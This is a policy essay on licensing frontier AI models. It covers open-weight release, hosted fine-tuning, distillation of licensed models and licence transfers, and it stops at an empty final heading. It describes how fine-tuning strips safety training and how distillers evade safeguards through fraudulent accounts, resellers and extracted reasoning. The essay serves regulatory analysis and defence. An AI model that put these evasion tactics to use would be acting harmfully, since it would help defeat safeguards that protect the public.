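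So the model people downloaded differed slightly from the one they had tried. That is sensible for a company improving a product, but it would undermine a safety review. Skill at finding flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and any tests of the preview version would have missed whatever the last three weeks added. A regulator would have to require the developer to publish exactly the weights that testers examined, or to repeat the relevant tests after each change. Tse and colleagues recommend such retesting whenever the post-training or the form of release changes materially.

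Mistral also announced the publication date when it opened the preview. Under a presumption against publication, a developer could not promise a date until the regulator had decided. Three weeks is also short for a regulator's review, since even the one in the American AI Security Act could take 30 days. However long a service period lasts, it shows only part of what the model could do without its safeguards, because customers use it with them on.

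Officials may never lift the presumption, because they would be blamed for allowing a release that ended in disaster, while few people would notice the research that a refusal prevented. Publishing the criteria in advance would help, and so would a deadline by which the regulator should have to give a reasoned answer. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would let a developer deploy its model if officials run out of time. That is tolerable for a service that the developer can later shut down, but much riskier for weights, which can't be recalled once released.

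### Fine-tuning through a service

Customers who want to adapt a model don't necessarily need its weights, because the developer can fine-tune a copy for them on its own machines. This hosted fine-tuning should require separate approval, because it carries some of the risk of releasing the weights but is reversible.

Fine-tuning access carries risk even when the developer keeps the weights. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a closed model entirely through its developer's fine-tuning service. Unlike with open weights, though, the developer can inspect the examples before training, test the altered copy before the customer gets it, monitor how the customer uses it, and delete it if something goes wrong.

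A developer that can detect abuse may still fail to do so. Even a customer who means no harm can upload harmless examples and get a copy that refuses less, so the developer has to test the copies as well as scan the data for dangerous content. A regulator could not review thousands of copies one by one, but it could approve the procedure: which subjects customers may train on, which tests every copy must pass, how long the developer keeps records and how quickly it can withdraw a copy. For a model with strong biological abilities, the permission might exclude biology or limit it to vetted laboratories.

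| Permission | What the developer can still see | What it can still undo | When to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Requests and answers | Any customer's access | After testing the finished model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The examples, the altered copy and its use | Any altered copy | After testing how far fine-tuning weakens the safeguards |
| Published weights | Altered versions that people share publicly | Nothing that people have already downloaded | After worst-case tests and a period of service |

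The regulator can allow hosted fine-tuning sooner than publishing the weights, and on weaker evidence, because a mistake with hosted fine-tuning is easier to correct. It could then learn from customers' fine-tuned copies how readily the safeguards wear off in ordinary use, which would help it decide later whether to allow publication. If the safeguards often fail under supervision, the developer is unlikely to be able to show that they will hold without it.

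Both kinds of access may also let a competitor train another model on the outputs, but publication makes this much harder to notice.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

When someone else alters a published model, the law has to determine who is responsible for the result. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the European rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical sign of such a change, the European Commission uses a one-third test, which compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original training.

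At the rental price assumed earlier, someone could spend around $22 million modifying the hypothetical model before that test applied. The attacker in OpenAI's exercise had a budget in the single-digit millions of dollars. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training, which is about one six-hundredth of the amount needed for the test to apply.

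Because the test measures compute, it will miss the removal of every safeguard from a dangerous model, which takes almost no compute but arguably changes the model's systemic risk a great deal. The test does make sense for its apparent purpose, which is to spare small companies the duties of a frontier developer when they adapt a model to, for example, Estonian tax law. It also covers a firm that uses somebody else's model as the starting point for what is really a new one.

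A licensing law could add a second test based on what the modification does. Anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a licensed model and distributes the result could take on a provider's duties, however little computing the change took. This would work against identifiable companies with reputations to protect, but it would do little about anonymous uploads, which are better addressed through the sites that host models. Tse and colleagues see those sites as the natural place to control access after publication, though they add that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

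With hosted fine-tuning, responsibility can stay with the developer, which trains and runs every copy. The licence should make this explicit. Customers will almost never meet the one-third test, so without such a term nobody would clearly be responsible for the altered copy.

### What a refusal would cost

Supporters of open weights claim several benefits, not all of which depend on publishing the newest model. Tse and colleagues mention independent scrutiny, safety research that needs access to a model's internals, use on private or offline computers, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, stronger defence against hacking, and less concentration of power in a few firms and countries.

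If a regulator refuses to let a developer publish a model's weights, the developer can still give vetted researchers access to the internals, and hosted fine-tuning can serve many neglected languages. Refusal is harder on a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company and so needs a copy on its own machines, or on a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier. These users could run an older or smaller open model, and how much they lose depends on how far it trails the best one. Özcan and colleagues support openness where developers can show it is safe, but admit that studies of the economic value of advanced open models are scarce, and their figures come from related fields such as open-source software.

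How far open models lag behind closed ones also affects how much a refusal improves safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in 2026. Its 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months depending on the task, so a single average can hide large differences between tasks.

Suppose that publishing the imagined model would cause $1 billion of harm a month and bring $600 million of benefits, beyond those of the hosted service. If another developer publishes an equally capable model four months later, a refusal gains:

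4 × (1 − 0.6) = $1.6 billion

With a lag of 12 months, refusal would gain $4.8 billion. If the harm and the benefit were reversed, it would lose the same amounts. A short lag therefore makes the decision less important, but it isn't a reason for the regulator to approve or refuse. Openness advocates sometimes argue that refusing is pointless because an equivalent will soon be available anyway, but that also means the people who wanted the model won't have to wait long.

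Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them. A software company with early access to a model that finds security flaws can fix its products before everyone else has the same tool, and those fixes still protect users after the lag has passed. This favours a delay with a plan for using the time over an open-ended refusal.

The lag also depends partly on the rules. It is short because developers such as Z.AI and Mistral choose to publish strong models. If one country refuses to allow a release, developers elsewhere can publish similar models, and the refusal harms that country's own companies more than it protects anyone. If all the countries with leading developers applied the same test, the lag would grow and each refusal would prevent more harm, but hospitals and others that depend on open weights would wait longer for stronger models.

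## Distillation of licensed models into unlicensed ones

Even if a regulator keeps a licensed model's weights off the internet, a competitor can use the model's answers to train another that no regulator has reviewed. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The student may gain some of the abilities for which the teacher needed a licence.

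### From probabilities to plain text

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean aimed to shrink large models so that they could serve many users cheaply. A model that reads handwritten digits gives a probability for every digit, and even the probabilities of the wrong digits are informative. If the large model (the teacher) gives a badly written 2 a higher probability of being a 3 than a 7, the small model (the student) can learn something about the digits' shapes. But these probabilities are often so close to zero that they barely affect the student's training.

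Their solution was to soften the probabilities. The teacher computes a score z for each possible answer, then converts the scores:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all answers j)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher scores an image 10 for the digit 2, 4 for 3 and 0 for 7. Considering only these three digits, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 70%, 21% and 9%, which gives the student a much stronger signal that the image looks more like a 3 than a 7.

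The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 when people use it. It usually does better if it also learns from the correct answers, in which case training minimises:

T² × (mismatch with the teacher's softened probabilities) + w × (mismatch with the correct answers)

The weight w is small. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's influence on the student by roughly T², and the multiplication restores it.

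*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of distillation that needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. The distiller sends the teacher a list of questions and trains the student to predict each answer word by word. A word carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but a long answer contains thousands of words. Answers that show the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful.

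### A training run too small to license

Suppose a company buys 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each from the imagined one-trillion-parameter model. It uses these 8 billion tokens once to train a student with 32 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 1/65,000 of a 10^26 FLOP threshold, and also below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require permission. Sixteen H100 chips could do the work in about a day. The computing would cost about $860 at the rental price assumed earlier, while the answers would cost $80,000 at an assumed $10 per million tokens.

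The student also had to learn language and general knowledge before it could benefit from the answers. If its developer trained it on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, that earlier training alone took over 10^24 FLOP. Whether the student needs approval may therefore depend on whether the law counts each run separately or adds up all of a model's training. The distinction matters only when the threshold is low, because a student of this size would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

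A law could also count the computation that produced the answers. At 2 × 10^12 operations per token, the teacher needed:

2 × 10^12 × (8 × 10^9) = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is ten times the compute used to train the student on the answers, but still far below a frontier threshold. The distiller also couldn't report the amount accurately, because outsiders usually don't know how large a commercial model is.

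### How much ability passes on

In Hinton and colleagues' digit recognition test, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network learned from the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors, closing about 90% of the gap. In speech recognition, a single model distilled from ten models kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging them.

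"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also describes a student trained on images of handwritten digits with every 3 removed. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after the researchers corrected a setting that made 3 too unlikely an answer. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits. A developer that blocks questions about one dangerous subject therefore can't assume that a student will learn nothing about it, although the effect is probably weaker when the student is trained only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities.

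DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed in January 2025 that distillation also works for reasoning in language models. It trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model, and they acquired much of R1's skill at mathematics and programming.

The evidence on hacking is less direct. Anthropic says that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, distilled hacking abilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If both are right, dangerous skills can spread through distillation. But no public test compares GLM-5.3 with a version trained without the American models' answers, so nobody outside Z.AI can say how much distillation added to its hacking ability.

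Safeguards are less likely than abilities to pass from the teacher model to the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain them, and the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, raises the same concern. Neither source gives measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. A student learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals, and a distiller who wants programming skill has little reason to collect them. The student also doesn't inherit filters that run alongside the teacher, like those that separate Fable from Mythos, because they are not part of the answers it trains on.

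The student's developer can add its own safeguards, and Z.AI evaluated GLM-5.3 before publishing it. A regulator therefore can't tell from the teacher's test results whether the student is safe, and would have to test the student directly.

### Accusations and replies

In January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" used its models' output, according to an Axios report cited in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026). A year later OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* covers this and Google's complaint about attempts to clone Gemini. Anthropic published more detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, and three American security agencies followed in September.

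| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Unnamed companies and researchers | More than 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| NSA, FBI and CISA, September 2026 | The same three, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024 |

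The campaign Anthropic attributes to MiniMax was about 16 times the size of the worked example, and the one it attributes to DeepSeek was less than a fifth the size of that example. Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek's accounts allegedly had Claude grade responses against set criteria, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. They also allegedly asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

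Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusations more credible, but Anthropic's announcement did not include the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

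The agencies' advisory gives the accusations more weight. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory disputes DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because that figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, they do not claim it directed them.

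None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations. The six companies in the advisory did not answer requests for comment. China's embassy in Washington dismissed the advisory as an attack on the country's AI development. PC Gamer reported that the embassy had called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander".

American developers may also distill other companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot's model has public weights, so using it doesn't require fraudulent accounts, but the abilities move between models in the same way.

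### Limits on access

A release licence could limit how many questions each customer may ask, but the limit would have to be extremely low to stop distillation. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Divided among that many accounts, the 800,000 questions in the example come to 40 each, and an ordinary programmer could easily ask more than that.

Limiting what a model's answers reveal is more promising. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports new controls that make it harder to extract Claude's written reasoning. For some newer models, new customers who connect their own software can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that older models with weaker safeguards can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

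Other methods alter the answers themselves. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes showing authorised users the full reasoning and everyone else an edited version. Ma and colleagues propose rewriting answers so that they stay correct but a student model learns less from them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says such defences are at an early stage, and warns that tests may overlook attackers who choose their questions strategically or process the answers afterwards.

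A regulator with jurisdiction over the licensed developer can enforce limits on access worldwide, because the developer controls its service wherever the customers are. But limits that hide a model's reasoning make it harder for customers to find its mistakes. Anthropic also warns that customers may have to adjust software that shortens a long conversation or changes the available tools partway through.

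### Identity checks and detection

Identity checks would make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Distillers often buy access from resellers, some of which Chinese users call "transfer stations", so a licence would also have to require checks by cloud companies and other authorised sellers. A regulator could punish a licensee that supplied careless resellers, but it would need a foreign government's help to act against an unauthorised reseller abroad. The checks would delay honest customers and require them to provide personal information. Students, start-ups and security researchers may be affected most, since Anthropic has already tightened verification for the programmes that serve them.

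Even perfect checks would not prevent all distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

Detection relies on patterns across many requests. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. Anthropic says its October measures cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90% to 99%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and distillers may have moved to other services. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company admits it doesn't know how long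 the defences will hold.

A service that received 100 million legitimate requests a day would block 100,000 of them even with an error rate of 0.1%. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including those its filters block by mistake. A licence that required detection should probably also require a way to appeal and get a refund.

The American agencies suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would have no way to know. Anthropic faced a similar complaint over Fable 5. At launch, it told users when it switched them to a weaker model because it suspected distillation, but it hid a separate safeguard on requests about developing frontier models, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. It apologised in June and made that safeguard visible, WinBuzzer (2026) reports.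 Hidden changes could also spoil independent tests of the model, so the agencies advise developers to inform researchers and evaluators.

Developers can catch more distillation campaigns by sharing information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing so by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A regulator could require all its licensees to take part, but a developer licensed elsewhere could decline and become the distillers' easiest target.

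### Terms of use

Major American developers already forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. If a customer breaks that rule, the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Tiwari (2026) explains in *Learning or Extraction?* that the contract does not bind someone who buys the answers from that customer. An American court's judgment may be hard to enforce in China even against a direct customer.

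Other American laws offer only partial help. Copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's answers. Trade secret law may do more. In a case Tiwari discusses, competitors had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and an appeals court held that the mass collection was improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. She thinks courts might extend this reasoning to distillation, but it is unclear whether they would do so if the distiller stayed within the developer's limits. She favours a narrow new law based on the method and scale of extraction.

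A licence could require developers to ban distillation in their terms and to make resellers impose the same ban on their customers. Most customers would be unaffected, but a ban on distillation into any competing model could stop a university from building a small open model for research. Developers also have a commercial reason to write the ban broadly, so a regulator should limit it to student models that could have dangerous abilities.

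### A licence for the student

A legislature could require approval for any model trained substantially on a licensed model's answers, however little compute its training used. This would address the gap in compute thresholds. The European Commission's one-third test would not, because the training in the example used at most about 0.15% as much compute as the student's earlier training, if that earlier training exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

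It is hard to show that one model was distilled from another. Developers can place a hidden statistical mark in their model's answers and later look for traces of it in a suspected student model. But a student may have learned from several models, and the public web now contains many answers copied from chatbots. Lawmakers would have to specify how much training on other models' answers counts as "substantial".

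Only a country where the student model's developer works or wants customers could enforce the duty, and that country could block a paid service more easily than published weights. The duty could also burden small developers severely, since applying for a licence might cost far more than the $860 of computing in the example. A law could reduce that burden by requiring a licence only for student models that show dangerous abilities in a short test.

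### Export rules

Export rules can restrict access to a model or to the chips used to train other models on its outputs. Those outputs are text, which is much harder to stop at a border than a shipment of chips. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, yet it has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude after gaining access through resellers.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because distilling at scale still takes advanced chips. The example only partly supports this, since chip controls could hardly prevent a one-day run on 16 chips, but they can limit how strong a model the distiller starts from. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise recommends that the White House's policy on distillation address access to advanced chips.

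*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required licences for some chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Such rules also affect companies that have never distilled a model, and they rely partly on foreign data-centre owners to check their customers. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to hold back its AI industry.

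### Bills in Congress

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April, addresses distillation most directly. As introduced, it covers extracting a closed model's abilities without authorisation in order to train another model, if the distiller gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the requests.

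The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign offenders, including companies that supply fraudulent accounts, and would require it to publish a list of those that had carried out extraction. Other officials would decide whether to restrict exports to later offenders, and the president could freeze offenders' American assets. The bill does not cover training that complies with the model owner's terms. But under a literal reading, a French laboratory that broke those terms could become an offender, so a private company's contract would help determine whom the government may punish. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

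The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence package, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists no distillation bill among them.

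The Senate's version of that package comes closer to a rule about student models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models by several Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. The section applies to military purchases, so private companies could still use the student models.

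The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have the government's standards institute work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A licensing body could later require its licensees to follow such standards.

### What the approval would have to mention

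If neither the training approval nor any law restricts access to the model, the developer may sell the model's answers in any quantity to anyone. The regulator could ask for an access plan before the run, covering bulk customers, resellers and how much of the model's reasoning users will see. The regulator would have to revisit the plan at release, when testers know which abilities are most worth protecting.

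Those conditions would bind only the licensee. If a foreign company had already collected 8 billion tokens, the regulator could fine the licensee for poor monitoring or order it to close accounts, but the foreign company would keep its data and could train any number of student models on it. The regulator would need power over release, triggered by a model's capabilities, to review those student models when they reach its own market.

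## What happens to an approval when the developer or the weights are sold

A company can acquire a licensed model's abilities by buying the developer, or only the weights, instead of distilling the model. Either purchase separates the company's security and management, the model, and the plan for using it, which the regulator considered together when it approved the training run. A licensing law would have to specify what the approval attaches to, and attaching it to only one of these would leave a gap.

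| Approval attaches to | If someone buys the company | If someone buys only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It continues, whoever the new owner is | It stays with the seller, and the buyer has none |
| The model | It continues | It passes to a buyer that nobody has checked |
| The run | It has no further effect once training ends | The same |

A licence could instead name the holder, the model and the places that store the weights, and require consent to change any of them. American nuclear law works roughly like this.

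### How nuclear licences change hands

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence without the regulator's written consent. It covers transfers made "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", so a sale forced by a court needs consent, and so does the purchase of a parent company that controls the licence holder.

Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.80, *Transfer of licenses*, applies this rule to reactors. The buyer has to provide as much information about its identity, expertise and finances as it would for a first licence, and explain the purpose of the deal. The NRC may also ask for the current holder's consent or a court order showing that the buyer has a right to the plant. It approves the transfer if the buyer is qualified and the deal is otherwise lawful. The NRC is assessing the buyer, so a sale doesn't trigger a new review of the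 reactor's whole design.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, when a new company takes over operating a plant, NRC staff check whether the company has the expertise to run it safely and how much of the existing workforce will change. If only the parent company changes, expertise is generally not an issue. Staff also check the insurance, whether there is enough money to operate the plant and eventually dismantle it, and whether it would be under foreign control. In 1999 AmerGen, which was half-owned by British Energy, took over the licence for Three Mile Island Unit 1. The NRC required that AmerGen's American co-owner keep control of safety decisions and that US citizens make them.

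The rule still applies in bankruptcy. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned and ran four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania with its affiliates, filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. In October 2019, a judge confirmed a plan that gave most of the company to its creditors, but the new owners also needed the NRC's consent, which they received that December. The company left bankruptcy in February 2020 under the name Energy Harbor.

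The rules for medicines are more relaxed. In the United States, a company can sell an approved drug application without asking the FDA first. The old and new owners notify the agency, and the new one agrees in writing to keep the promises and meet the conditions that its predecessor accepted. The authorisation stays with the product, which makes sense if most of the danger lies in a molecule that the agency has already reviewed.

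A hosted frontier model is more like the reactor, because its safety depends on who guards the weights and runs the safeguards. After open-weight release, the drug rule would probably be enough, because a buyer of the developer gets little that the public can't already download, apart from any remaining duties.

### When the whole company is sold

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. The deal gave SpaceX the models, the Colossus supercomputer and the social network X, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. No public body is known to have reviewed what the merger meant for the models' safety, and there was no training licence that could have triggered a review.

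Elon Musk led both companies, so a rule based only on who is in charge might not have counted the merger as a change. Under the nuclear rule, a new parent company is enough to require consent. An AI regulator would want to know whether the new parent could cut the developer's security budget, overrule its safety staff or move the weights to another data centre. If none of that was going to change, the review could be short.

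A developer can also lose the staff who protect a model without being sold. In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A similar deal could give a large company a frontier model and the people who understand it. The approved developer would remain legally independent but have few staff left to guard its own copy. A transfer clause should therefore also cover the loss of people or equipment the approval relied on.

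### When only the weights are sold

Selling a reactor leaves the seller without a reactor, but a seller of weights can keep a copy. At two bytes per parameter, the imagined one-trillion-parameter model fits into a file of about two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it takes less than half an hour to send:

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

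Each sale of the weights could add a holder instead of replacing one, because the seller could keep a copy. The regulator would have to decide whether the seller must delete its copies or whether both companies need a licence. It would also have to stop the seller from giving bidders the weights to inspect, since an unsuccessful bidder could keep them. Bidders could test the model through a hosted service instead.

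Nuclear law regulates possession of dangerous material separately from operation of a reactor. The NRC's *Inalienability of licenses* prohibits anyone from transferring a right to possess plutonium or enriched uranium without the agency's written consent, even if no reactor is involved. An AI law could require similar consent to hold a frontier model's weights.

A buyer of the weights would not have everything that made the model safe to release. Filters and account monitoring run outside the weights, and the people who run them may stay with the seller. Approval to hold the weights should therefore not include permission to release the model until the buyer has shown that its own safeguards work.

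### Partners that host or resell a model

A developer may let a partner serve a model from the partner's machines. If the partner can run or alter the weights by itself, the developer has in effect transferred them, whatever the contract calls it. If the partner only rents out the machines and the developer keeps control of the model, a check of the data centre's security may be enough. The NRC faced a similar question about companies that operate reactors for their owners, and in 2001 it published guidance on when hiring one requires a transfer review.

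Other partners resell access without holding the weights. Cursor, a programming tool, offered its users OpenAI's models alongside others. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, an admission that concerned distillation.

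OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline came, then agreed on 2 December to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies have not disclosed the protections.

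The clause did let OpenAI reconsider a partner whose owner had changed, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the new terms address the original worry. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX, and Clubic reports speculation that it wanted the revenue before its stock market listing. In August, Anthropic made the opposite decision about the same buyer and promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. In June 2025, however, Anthropic had restricted Claude in another coding tool, Windsurf, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it.

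Suppliers will use such clauses to protect their business as well as the public. A regulator that approved a model for vetted customers would need its own rule that a customer's vetting lapses, after a short grace period, when the customer changes owners. No authority is known to have reviewed the Cursor deal for safety.

SpaceX also acquired the models Cursor had made. One of them, Composer 2, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 as its base, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. So the sale of a company that has never done a frontier training run can still transfer a capable model, and a transfer rule limited to training licensees would not cover that sale.

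### The sale of a site that hosts other people's models

On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* to keep the site open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027.

NDTV reports that the US Justice Department has asked how the purchase would affect competition, including whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic distribution point for AI. No safety review has been reported. Yet regulators may come to rely on hosting sites to remove unsafe altered copies of published models, and removal depends on the owner's willingness. Huang promises to help improve safety and model evaluation, but makes no specific commitment about removals. Nvidia would also be policing its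 own models, more than 500 of which are on the site.

Promises about independence may not last either. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Delangue approached him about the sale. If an approval relied on a host to enforce its conditions, those conditions should be written duties that pass to the next owner.

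### Insolvency

When a developer runs out of money, an administrator has to sell its assets to pay its creditors, and a frontier model's weights may be among the most valuable. The highest bidder may be a company that the regulator would not have allowed to train the model. Meanwhile, security staff may leave, and the cloud provider may cut off service over unpaid bills.

In the United States, a licence term that ends approval automatically on bankruptcy could fail in court. Bankruptcy law stops government bodies from revoking a licence solely because its holder is bankrupt or hasn't paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), when it held that the communications regulator could not cancel a bankrupt company's radio licences for missed payments. Ending an AI licence would also do little good if the weights stayed on a poorly guarded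 server. It would be safer for the licence to require the developer to hand the weights to an approved custodian if it can no longer guard them as required.

Owners of nuclear reactors must show they can pay to dismantle them. The equivalent reserve for a model could be much smaller, enough to pay for several months of secure storage and a supervised deletion. The developer would also need to keep a register of every copy of the model from the start of training. Otherwise, an administrator who arrives after most of the staff have left could not know which copies to protect.

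### Writing a transfer clause

The clause would first require the developer, or its administrator, to notify the regulator of a planned sale before anyone outside gets the weights, and the buyer to state what it intends to do with the model. The NRC posts licence transfer applications on its website, and for reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public notice of receipt of a license transfer application* also requires a notice in the Federal Register. An AI regulator could publish the names of the parties and the proposed uses but keep the security plan confidential.

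The regulator would have to consent in writing before control passes, and silence should never count as consent, because deleting the buyer's copy may not undo a bad transfer. "Control" needs a broad definition. Nuclear regulators look at whether a foreign interest has the power to direct a licensee's decisions, even if it never uses that power. By that standard, an investor who can veto an AI developer's security budget might need approval even if it doesn't own most of the shares.

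The new check should focus on what the sale changes. If SpaceX had bought the developer of the imagined model and kept its staff, data centre and customers, the regulator would mainly examine SpaceX's finances and its power over safety decisions. A buyer of the weights alone would need a full security inspection. A buyer that planned to remove safeguards or offer fine-tuning would also need a new release approval.

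The buyer has to take on the seller's duties from the first day, including incident reporting, limits on internal use and any repairs the seller had promised. The seller should remain responsible for any copies it keeps. If no buyer qualifies by a deadline, the custodian could keep storing the weights as long as someone pays, and delete them when the money runs out. Copies that were never on the register could still exist after that.

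### Export controls and investment screening

Some governments can already block certain transfers on national security grounds. A US rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but that May the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Officials still have other export powers, which they used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department's November rule covers chips, so it doesn't replace the licence requirement for weights.

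The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign company's purchase of an American developer and attach conditions, and the president can block the deal. Neither this screening nor export control would normally apply to a sale between two American companies, such as SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires notice before anyone, British or foreign, takes control of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. It also lets ministers examine purchases of assets such as valuable information, which could include weights sold on their own. But ministers judge these deals on national security, so they might approve a careless British buyer.

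### What a consent rule costs

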